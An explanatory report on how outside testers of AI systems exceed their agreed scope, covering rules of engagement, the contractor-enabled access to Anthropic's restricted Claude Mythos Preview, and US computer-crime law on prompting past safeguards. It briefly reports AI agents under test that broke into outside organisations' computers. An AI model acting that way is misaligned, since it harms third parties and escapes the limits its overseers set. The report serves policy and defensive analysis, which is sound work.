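# When external testers of AI systems go beyond their agreed scope

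## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what is scope?

External testing of an AI system is testing by anyone outside the company that developed it. External testers include government institutes, specialist firms, contract workers, people competing for prize money and uninvited researchers. Most have some form of permission, which sets their scope, meaning what they may test and how. Testers sometimes go beyond that scope, for example by trying a model they find that the company never meant to open to outsiders.

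Developers also test their own models, which they know far better than an outsider can, but a team that built a system and wants to release it may miss its faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this danger of self-confirmation as a reason for using outside testers. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, added that outside assessors can rerun or review the developer's tests, try different methods, or supply knowledge that few AI companies have in-house, such as expertise in biological weapons. The public also has an interest in independent validation, in which a competent party checks a claim about a system and produces a result that the developer does not control and others can examine. An expert who fills a gap in the developer's team is useful but does not provide independent validation by doing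 so.

Regulators have begun to ask for outside testing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't define "appropriate". According to the evaluation firm Apollo Research (2026), several companies have voluntarily given outsiders access to their systems before release.

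### Kinds of test

People use "red teaming" for almost any test of an AI system. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this usage. In the narrower sense, red teaming means testing a system, with permission, by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. For example, a red teamer might try to talk a chatbot into giving advice that its developer trained it to refuse.

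A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as a series of practice break-ins, and counting the successes. Refusals spoil the measurement, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* therefore separates tests of maximal capability, which usually come before the developer adds safeguards, from tests of the safeguards themselves. This is how outside testers get access to models that will answer nearly any request.

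Penetration testing is older and comes from network security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as testing in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the protections of an application, system or network. At an AI company, the usual targets would be the accounts, servers and software around a model.

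A bug bounty is a standing public offer to pay for reports of flaws. Nobody negotiates a contract with each finder, so the published conditions serve as the contract. They commonly require good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm. They also tend to require coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In return, a company may offer safe harbour, which is any promise or legal rule that protects testers from lawsuits, prosecution or bans if they keep to stated conditions.

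### The testers and what they can reach

A company can give a tester the public product, which is the least sensitive option, an early version (often a snapshot saved during training), or a version with lowered safeguards. The extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including a harmful one. Some testers get a model that the company has not released and may never release. These categories overlap, since an unreleased model can come with its filters on or off. Access also varies in depth. Black-box access lets the tester send prompts and read answers, while white-box access also lets the tester inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies between them.

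Commissioned evaluators, who test under an agreement with the company, generally get the most access. Some are government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that the London defence institute RUSI published with Google's support. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with three companies in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The news site ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently lowered or removed safeguards for these tests.

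Evaluation firms such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular get similar access for short periods. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without safeguards, and several others could read its written reasoning. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. A team that runs out of time has a motive to keep using an account that was left open by mistake.

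Contract workers, often working through an intermediary company, rate a model's answers or write questions to probe it. Many see only what a work screen shows, such as two answers to compare. Others see much more. OpenAI, for example, invited a panel of subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice.

On crowd platforms, members of the public compete to break AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes Gray Swan's platform, which has a community of about 15,000 people. The models in its public contests have their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards. It vets the participants in these private contests and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

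Bounty hunters mostly test the public product or whatever else the bounty's terms cover. Uninvited researchers, who have no agreement beyond the public terms of use or a published disclosure policy, can normally test only the public product. Its safeguards can hide the underlying model's abilities, and its request limits may leave researchers with too few results to support a conclusion.

### Scope and rules of engagement

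Authorisation is permission to use a system, given by someone entitled to give it. Scope is the set of systems, methods, purposes and dates that the permission covers. Testers and owners write down the scope in rules of engagement, which also settle when to stop, whom to tell and what to do with data. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the parties agree these rules before the test, and the rules authorise the team to carry out the listed activities without further permission.

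The template in Scarfone and colleagues has places for the test's boundaries, schedule, contacts, halting criteria, data handling and signatures, and for an "exclude list" of systems that the team may not test. An engagement letter for an AI model could follow the same outline. In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield AI writes to an evaluation firm called Pell Assessments:

> You may test our unreleased model L-4, through the account we issue to the five people in the annex. You may not use our other models, our staff tools or any computer outside the test environment, even if you can reach them.
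>
> The purpose is to measure how well L-4 finds weaknesses in the practice programs we supply. You may write your own prompts and tools. You may not retrain the model or use it for other work.
>
> Access begins on 1 February and lasts 20 business days.
>
> Keep all transcripts encrypted, show them to nobody outside your team, and delete them 30 days after your final report.
>
> Stop at once if you reach a system or model this letter does not list, if you see another person's data, or if L-4 contacts a computer outside the test environment. Resume only when we agree in writing.
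>
> Report all of this, and all your findings, to Ingrid Vale, our head of external testing, who answers the number below day and night. We will agree a date for publication with you.
>
> Signed for Larkfield AI and for Pell Assessments

The words "even if you can reach them" deal with unintended access, which is access that works technically but that the owner did not mean the tester to have. A login can work even if Larkfield never agreed to its use, and the letter settles the question of permission in advance.

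### Three ways of going beyond scope

A person may use access that nobody granted. For example, a Pell tester might notice that the account also opens L-5, Larkfield's next model, and ask it some questions. Or the account might still work on the twenty-first day, and the tester might keep using it. Hurel and colleagues call the second problem access persistence and list it among operational failures, along with accidental exposure. One of their examples is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for its gig workers open to anyone. The April 2026 case of a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, is also about the use of access that nobody granted.

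A person may instead use granted access for another purpose, or report the results outside the agreed channel. The Pell tester might use L-4 to look for holes in a paying client's software, or send transcripts to a newspaper. The motive could be greed, or a belief that Larkfield is withholding a dangerous finding. Charnock and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an evaluator uses a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. Contracts commonly forbid such things, but a technical barrier may not stop them, because the person is using the account and model that the letter allows.

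The last possibility is that an AI agent under test acts outside the boundary set for it. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person choosing each step. The Pell tester starts L-4 on a practice program, and L-4 finds an open connection and attacks a stranger's website without any person deciding that it should. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (August 2026) reported that models from three companies had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

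This division is based on what happened to the permission. Hurel and colleagues instead sort security risks by cause, into deliberate exploitation by an adversary, compromise without malicious intent, and misbehaviour by the model. Their scheme suits a company deciding what to defend against. It does not easily fit a researcher who knowingly uses access that was left unsecured, means no harm and wants to learn whether the model is safe. That researcher acts on purpose, so "unintentional" is wrong, and "adversary" is hardly fair. Much of the argument over testing beyond scope concerns people like this.

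### Where a habit from network security strains

Rules of engagement were developed for testing computers and networks, and there is a case for applying them in full to AI. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams should adopt the methods of cybersecurity red teams, because most AI systems are models inside many layers of ordinary software and attackers target the weakest part. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage in which a security team would agree its rules with the host. Researchers may leave this stage out of their papers, so practice could be better than the review suggests. The argument is a good one for unintended access, since a forgotten login is the same fault in a payroll system as in a language model's software.

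The comparison with penetration testing weakens once a tester has gained access. A penetration tester who finds a way into a payroll database can note the fact and leave without reading anything. A tester who wants to confirm that a model is helpful-only will probably ask it something, and every question uses the ability the company was withholding, so it is hard to prove the access without using it. Network rules of engagement mainly protect the tested organisation from the test, but a model's answer can also help someone harm people who have no connection with the company.

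Records of ordinary model use also reveal little about the user's purpose. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did. In a network test, such a record can help show that a tester exceeded the scope, because one who copies the salary file has usually gone too far. With a model, the record consists of prompts, and an evaluator measuring the model's skill at hacking may send the same prompts as a thief who wants to hack. Sometimes the text isn't logged at all, because OpenAI offers certain evaluators an arrangement under which it retains none of their data.

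Reporting a flaw is also harder. Coordinated disclosure works best when a fix is on the way, but Sinha and colleagues observe that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. A tester who waits for one before publishing could wait indefinitely. For example, researchers have studied inputs crafted to fool image classifiers for over a decade with little progress.

A scope letter is less effective when the system being tested is an agent. Its list of permitted methods binds the people who sign it, but an agent chooses its own way to a goal. Apollo Research describes such systems as harder to predict, verify or contain. Larkfield's letter can require Pell's staff to stop when L-4 contacts an outside computer, but by then the contact has taken place. Keeping an agent within scope depends at least as much on how well the test environment is closed off as on what the parties signed.

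## What happened with the contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview?

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had spent two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to chosen organisations. One member had permission to use other Anthropic technology because of contract work evaluating the company's models. Most public information about the case comes from that person, who remains anonymous.

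### A restricted release

Mythos was publicly known before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak had revealed the model's existence. Anthropic then acknowledged that some early customers were trying it. People who collect news of unreleased models therefore had 12 days to look for it before the announcement.

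Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model for defensive work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and about 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because of its hacking ability. In the company's tests, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks. The partners were to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool, which depended on keeping other people from using the model.

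### The account Bloomberg's source gave

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and on a person "familiar with the matter", who feared reprisal and asked for anonymity. The person also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The long extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* makes clear that this source was also the contract worker whose access the group used.

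The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and its hobby was finding out about unreleased AI models. According to the source, members got into Mythos on the day it was announced. They made an educated guess about where it was online, partly from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a start-up that does training work for several AI developers. The source already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company that had hired the source to evaluate Anthropic's models.

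The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. It had run no cybersecurity prompts on Mythos. Members tried tasks such as building simple websites, which were less likely to attract Anthropic's attention. The source also said the group could reach "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". The group still had access to Mythos when Bloomberg published its story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

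### What Anthropic said

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It had seen no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic's cautious wording commits it to very little, since a company can investigate a report without accepting that it is true. The Reuters story that Arab News ran as *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) kept that wording. The AFP story that Khaleej Times ran as *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) instead said Anthropic was investigating "unauthorised access", as if the company had already conceded that the access had happened.

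Anthropic's reassurance about its own systems covers less than it may seem to. The danger with Mythos was that the wrong people could give it tasks, and they could do that from inside the vendor's environment without touching anything else. Anthropic also made the statement while it was still investigating, so it may have lacked evidence only because it had not finished searching. As quoted in the press, the statement covered only Mythos and did not address the claim about other unreleased models.

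### How far the evidence goes

The live demonstration is good evidence that the source could reach Mythos when Bloomberg was watching. It is much weaker evidence about the previous two weeks, including when the group first got in, how many people used the model, and what they asked it. The documents and screenshots may support some of these details.

The evidence that the group behaved well comes largely from the source, who had obvious reasons to make it look harmless. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* sarcastically pointed out that the public was being asked to trust an unknown group about its use of a supposedly fearsome model. But the source also said that members chose dull tasks to avoid getting caught, which someone inventing an innocent story would be unlikely to volunteer. That detail makes the account more believable, but it also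 means that the members expected Anthropic to object, and that the harmless prompts are weak evidence of good intentions.

Some claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. The source said that the group had access to other unreleased models, but Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a technology blog post, stated that the group regularly used them. Screenshots that supposedly showed Anthropic's internal systems also circulated online. Botcrawl's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Fell Into the Wrong Hands* sensibly treated these separately from the Bloomberg story, because no outside reporting or response from Anthropic supported them.

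### Where the accounts disagree

The most important disagreement is about whose credentials the group used. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* say the credentials belonged to the member who worked as a contractor. A security company's blog post, PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, instead refers to a "contractor credential compromise", which suggests that somebody stole them and that the contractor was a victim. Bloomberg's account supports the first version, because its source described using access that came with the job.

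The idea of a theft may have come from the Mercor breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The same article says the worker opened Mythos to "colleagues", which suggests the group worked at one firm. Bloomberg described them as members of a Discord channel, so "colleagues" is probably loose wording.

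It is also unclear whether the source was still doing the contract work. The Next Web describes a person "currently employed" at the contractor, while the extract on Slashdot describes the source only as having "performed contract work" for the company that provided the access. If the job had ended, this was also a case of access persistence, meaning that the old account still worked afterward.

It is also unclear whether the source's permission covered Mythos. Devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* states that Anthropic had given the vendor access to the model. But if the vendor had assigned the source to work on Mythos, the source would presumably have known where to find it, and the group had to guess. More likely, the source had permission to use other models and the same access happened to work for Mythos. The access would then be unintended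 in the strict sense, which matters legally. Nobody has suggested that the group's other members had any permission.

Several outlets attributed the access to the guess alone. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), for example, leaves out the contractor's permission. The blogger Kyars objected in *Mythos* (2026) that a well-designed system would refuse a stranger even after a correct guess. Kyars thinks the guess worked because the contractor's permission was too loosely defined. This explanation fits Bloomberg's account better, but it is an inference, because neither Anthropic nor the vendor had explained how the permissions were set up.

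The vendor's identity caused further confusion. Bloomberg withheld the name "for security reasons", and nothing it reported identifies the vendor as Mercor, which appears in the story as the source of the leaked details. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Third-Party Vendor "Project Glasswing" Named in Mythos Breach Investigation*, the site BetaNews named the vendor environment as "Project Glasswing" on 2 May. This looks like a mistake, because Project Glasswing is Anthropic's own programme. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, also gives inconsistent dates for the access, placing it both in February and on the day of the model's debut, 7 April.

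### What became of the investigation

Press coverage has not revealed an outcome. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that the scope and duration of the access were still unconfirmed, and Devtake found on 29 April that no outlet had named the contractor's company. Later news reports do not seem to have identified the group's members or mentioned a lawsuit, prosecution or dismissal. Anthropic presumably closed the access route after learning of it, but the coverage does not establish when this happened or how many other people might have used the route.

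By late summer Anthropic was publicly addressing other incidents. Its statement of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, opens with cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers during tests.

### How people read the case

The mildest explanation is that some enthusiasts were curious. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had amounted to a challenge, much like the contests where hackers compete to break into a practice system. That helps explain why people tried to get in. But the coverage doesn't describe them examining the model's safeguards or telling Anthropic how they got access, so they weren't testers in any useful sense. The Next Web accepted that the group might have been merely curious but called intent an unreliable safeguard for a tool that can write attacks on its own.

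Many security specialists were more interested in the weak access control the group had exposed. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, called the failure "entirely imaginable" in an interview for Hart (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*. Hart added that the Mercor breach was known before the release of Mythos, so Anthropic could have prepared for guesses of this kind. Olejnik also said that the company could log and track use of its models, yet it was a reporter who uncovered the access.

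Commentators agreed less about what needed fixing. Kyars's diagnosis implies that Anthropic should have tied each permission to particular models. One Slashdot reader wondered how much work it could have been to set up separate permissions for Mythos. The Next Web blamed the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's, which suggests that vendors need stricter supervision. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". This may be right as a general warning, but it explains this case poorly. The access reportedly came through a company that evaluated models under contract, so having fewer partners might not have prevented it.

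The exposure was useful because Anthropic and its competitors learned of a weakness before it caused any known harm. The group deserves only limited credit for this. According to the source, members kept using the model and tried to avoid notice, so Anthropic could not start repairs until the press got involved. Established research norms cover that choice in detail.

Others focused on the contractor's conduct. Gizmodo wrote that the source had "abused" a worker's access, and *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, treated the affair as an ordinary example of vendor and contractor risk. The terms of the source's contract are not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which promise the source broke. But an evaluation company gives its workers access to models so that they can evaluate them, and it is hard to imagine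 one letting them share a restricted model with friends from a chat channel. Poor controls at Anthropic would not excuse this, although they do explain how a single worker could do so much.

The most alarming interpretation was that more malicious people could have done the same, or already had. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it's already been breached by China," reasoning that a foreign state could surely manage what a Discord group had managed. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies didn't have access too. Pia Hüsch of the defence institute RUSI was more careful, telling Hart that the case showed how many people might be able to access such a model without sophisticated means, and that some of those who would want it have a lot of money.

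The evidence supports Hüsch's version but nothing stronger. Lindner offered no sign that China had used Mythos, and the known route required a contractor's permission, which most strangers lack. A spy agency could probably obtain that by recruiting a worker or stealing a password. The case is therefore fair evidence that hostile users had an opportunity to use Mythos, but no evidence that any of them did.

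Daring Fireball also argued that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the lapse was colossal, or the lapse was minor and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Others already suspected exaggeration, including Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, who had that week called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The group had access for two weeks without known harm, but it says it avoided hacking tasks, so this is almost no evidence of how well the model hacks. Better evidence came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and said it had found and fixed 271 flaws with the preview, though Tom's Hardware noted that older models could find many of the same bugs more slowly. On balance, the first possibility looks nearer the truth, and the lack of known harm was due in large part to the intentions of the people who happened to get in.

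The timing was awkward for Anthropic in Washington. The company was suing the Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web observed that part of Anthropic's case was the claim that it rigorously controls access to its best models. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group had been using Mythos for two weeks while CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical computer systems, had no access to it.

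## When is using unintended access unlawful?

American law makes it a crime to bypass a barrier that keeps a person out of all or part of a computer, but courts have not settled what counts as a barrier. British law is simpler and stricter, making it an offence to knowingly use a program or data without permission, whatever the motive. European Union law falls between the two. A tester who commits no crime under any of these laws may still have broken a contract.

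No court appears to have ruled on someone using an AI model that its developer had left accessible by mistake, as the contractor in the Mythos case may have done. Lawyers therefore reason from rulings about police databases, web pages and credit card accounts.

### The two American access offences

The main U.S. federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to get information from a computer by deliberately using it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Of these two phrases, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* defines only "exceeds authorized access", as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter in that way.

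A stranger who uses a stolen password to log in to Larkfield AI, the invented developer from the sample letter, has gained access without authorization. A tester from Pell Assessments, the invented evaluation firm, who uses a valid account to get into Larkfield's locked payroll files has exceeded authorized access.

A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A company can also sue, but it usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. This includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and checking for damage.

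There is no settled way to put a dollar value on a conversation with a restricted model. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) points out that the penalties depend on the value of the information, not on how dangerous it is. The CFAA's separate fraud offence does not cover people who obtain only the use of a computer, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Someone who ran an expensive model day and night could exceed that figure, though prosecutors would still have to prove an intent to defraud.

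### Van Buren and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database after a man secretly working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to do it. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

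Much of Barrett's majority opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) is about the word "so" in the statute, which covers information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to refer to any stated limit on the circumstances of access, including its purpose. Barrett took it to refer to the method already described in the definition, which is using a computer that the person may use. On her reading, an employee commits an offence by getting into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a forbidden reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

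Barrett added that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals, since many employers forbid personal use of work computers and many websites have terms that users ignore. It would also make criminal liability depend on how such rules were worded. If one police department forbade using a database for private purposes and another forbade using information from the database for private purposes, only breaking the first rule would be a crime.

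The decision settles one common kind of testing beyond scope. If Pell's letter lets a tester use the model L-4 to measure its hacking skill, and the tester uses it to write a novel, this offence does not apply, because the tester was allowed to access L-4.

*Van Buren* is much less helpful when the same account also opens L-5, a model that the letter forbids. In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether a contract or policy can be a gate, or only a technical barrier. Another footnote links authorisation with authentication, a check of the user's credentials. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) was at first puzzled that the court could reject a workplace policy as a basis for guilt and still leave room for policies. Kerr, a law professor whose work the court cited, concluded that the CFAA is now a law of trespass and that lower courts must separate real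 barriers from "speed bumps". He favours authentication as the test. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also treats it as uncertain whether terms of service or a warning letter can close a gate, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

If a written rule can make access unauthorized, the tester's access to L-5 was unauthorized, because Larkfield's letter put L-5 off limits. If only a restriction in code can do so, the access was authorized, because Larkfield's own software gave the tester access. The facts of Van Buren do not resolve this, because Van Buren's department let him into the database for some purposes, whereas Larkfield never permitted the tester to use L-5 for any.

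### Guessed addresses, public pages and broken terms

The Mythos group reportedly guessed where the model was. The nearest American precedent is a case that began in 2010, when AT&T's website showed an iPad owner's email address on the login page if the web address contained the right device number. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Andrew Auernheimer*, Daniel Spitler discovered that changing the number produced other customers' email addresses. He wrote a program that collected about 114,000 of them, and his associate Andrew Auernheimer gave them to a news site. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, who received a 41-month prison sentence.

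In *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), the Third Circuit appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had wrongly brought the case in New Jersey, where neither the two men nor the servers had been. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether guessing an address is a crime. They noted in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence of a breached password or code barrier. *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation* (2014), a commentary by the law firm Seyfarth, took this as a sign that the court leaned towards a narrow reading of the CFAA. That may be right, but the footnote concerned New Jersey's own computer crime law and was not needed for the result, so a defendant could cite it but not rely on it.

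Accessing public web pages carries less legal risk. LinkedIn ordered a data company called hiQ to stop copying its members' public profiles. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found a serious question whether access can be "without authorization" when a site generally requires no permission. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it did not settle the question. It also offers little protection to someone who uses a restricted model, because such a service normally requires an account. hiQ eventually lost on other grounds when the trial court ruled later in 2022 that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

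A warning from the owner matters more when a service requires a login. Mondaq summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with the company, but Facebook could revoke that access. The rule still has force, and in March 2026 a federal district court relied on the CFAA to stop Perplexity's browser assistant from shopping on Amazon for its users (Wu, 2026). Testers whose permission is unclear may therefore lose it once the developer writes to tell them to stop.

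Breaking a website's general terms is a weaker basis for a charge. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for race and sex discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They argued that the CFAA violated their right to free speech. Judge John Bates avoided the constitutional question by holding that the Act does not make it a crime merely to breach a consumer website's terms, according to a report on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. *Van Buren* supported the same reading a year later, and together the two decisions make it unlikely that an uninvited researcher would be prosecuted for testing a public chatbot for bias in breach of its terms.

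### Is prompting past a safeguard "access"?

Most outside testers of AI use a valid account rather than a guessed address, and write a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), published before Van Buren, raised the possibility that such testers could break the CFAA. It explains that someone who sends queries to a machine-learning system already has permission to use it, and so could be an insider who exceeds that permission.

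In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Kumar (2024) say that a person who has no permission to use a model at all and gets information out of it is almost certainly liable. Good motives are no defence, because liability depends on whether the person meant to gain access. If the person has an account, they think the case for liability is reasonable but not conclusive.

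The idea of an "area" is hard to apply to a chatbot. Van Buren's examples of areas are files, folders and databases. A chatbot has a box for the user's prompt, filters, a set of hidden instructions and the model itself, and nobody knows which of these a court would treat as separate areas. Suppose a user persuades the model to reveal private training data. If a person must enter an off-limits area to break the law, the user has not broken it, because they never entered one. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools someone inside into giving away a secret. But Barrett's summary of the rule refers to obtaining information located in an off-limits area, so a prosecutor could argue that how the user obtained it doesn't matter.

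Kilovaty argues that a developer's content restrictions are code, so deliberately bypassing them is unauthorised access. He mainly compares this to a well-known attack in which someone types commands into a website's form to make its database release restricted records. Courts and scholars generally regard that as hacking. He also thinks it does not matter that a model writes its answer instead of fetching a stored file, since the user obtains information in both cases. However, he admits that it is hard to say when a safeguard is strong enough to be a real barrier, and suggests that the law might have to look at what the model produced.

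*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a later paper, rejects most of this. It calls it a stretch to treat prompting as hacking, because the user asks questions that the system answers and neither spoofs a password nor bypasses a true code restriction. If someone uses the answer to break into another computer, the break-in may be a crime, but using the AI is not. The paper extends the argument to people who retrain a downloadable model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already given them the whole model.

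This seems the better reading for ordinary refusals, because a model that declines to explain something and then explains it after a cleverly worded request has not let the user into a new part of the computer. Kilovaty's comparison works better when the prompt extracts something the developer stored and kept secret, such as another customer's data. No court has ruled on the distinction, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the CFAA's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question.

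The CFAA has a separate offence of intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Albert and colleagues think a prompt that only reveals information would rarely qualify, because courts have generally held that disclosure is not damage. Slowing a service down can count as damage. In one case, a trade union's flood of calls and emails qualified because it interfered with a company's ability to use its systems. An outside tester who sends so many automated prompts that other customers lose service therefore faces a legal risk even if the tester was authorized to access the system. Prosecutors would still have to show that the tester intended the damage.

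Companies have an incentive to describe unintended uses of their systems as hacking. Albert and colleagues note that OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit, accused the *New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI made this argument in a legal filing, and the court was not deciding a hacking claim.

### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. The work must also be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. The department's example of bad faith is finding flaws to extort money from the owners (Legal News,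 2022). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

The charging policy may not protect much AI safety testing. A login that opens the wrong model is plainly a security flaw, but it is harder to describe a model's racial bias, or its tendency to flatter a user's delusions, as one. The policy mentions safety only in the part about how researchers use their results. In April 2024 the department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to support legal protection for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs. The letter suggests that the department would be reluctant to prosecute such work, but it did not amend the charging policy.

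When a tester reaches a restricted model by accident, the policy protects checking the access flaw more clearly than it protects studying the model. A tester who spends a week measuring L-5's biases is no longer there "solely" to investigate the faulty login. The department's commentary is somewhat more reassuring about the charge of exceeding authorised access. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the commentary stresses technical barriers. Under the policy, prosecutors should bring that charge only where code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and a contract alone is not enough.

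The federal policy does not stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it. It also does not cover states' own computer crime laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that a company's promise not to sue does not stop a prosecutor. It also warns that laws on content can apply even when access is proper. In some countries, knowingly getting an image model to produce certain kinds of pictures is an offence, even when done to test the model.

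### Copyright, contracts and secrets

American copyright law prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one to let them bypass protections on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused, following the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register found that the researchers' problems, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not have solved them.

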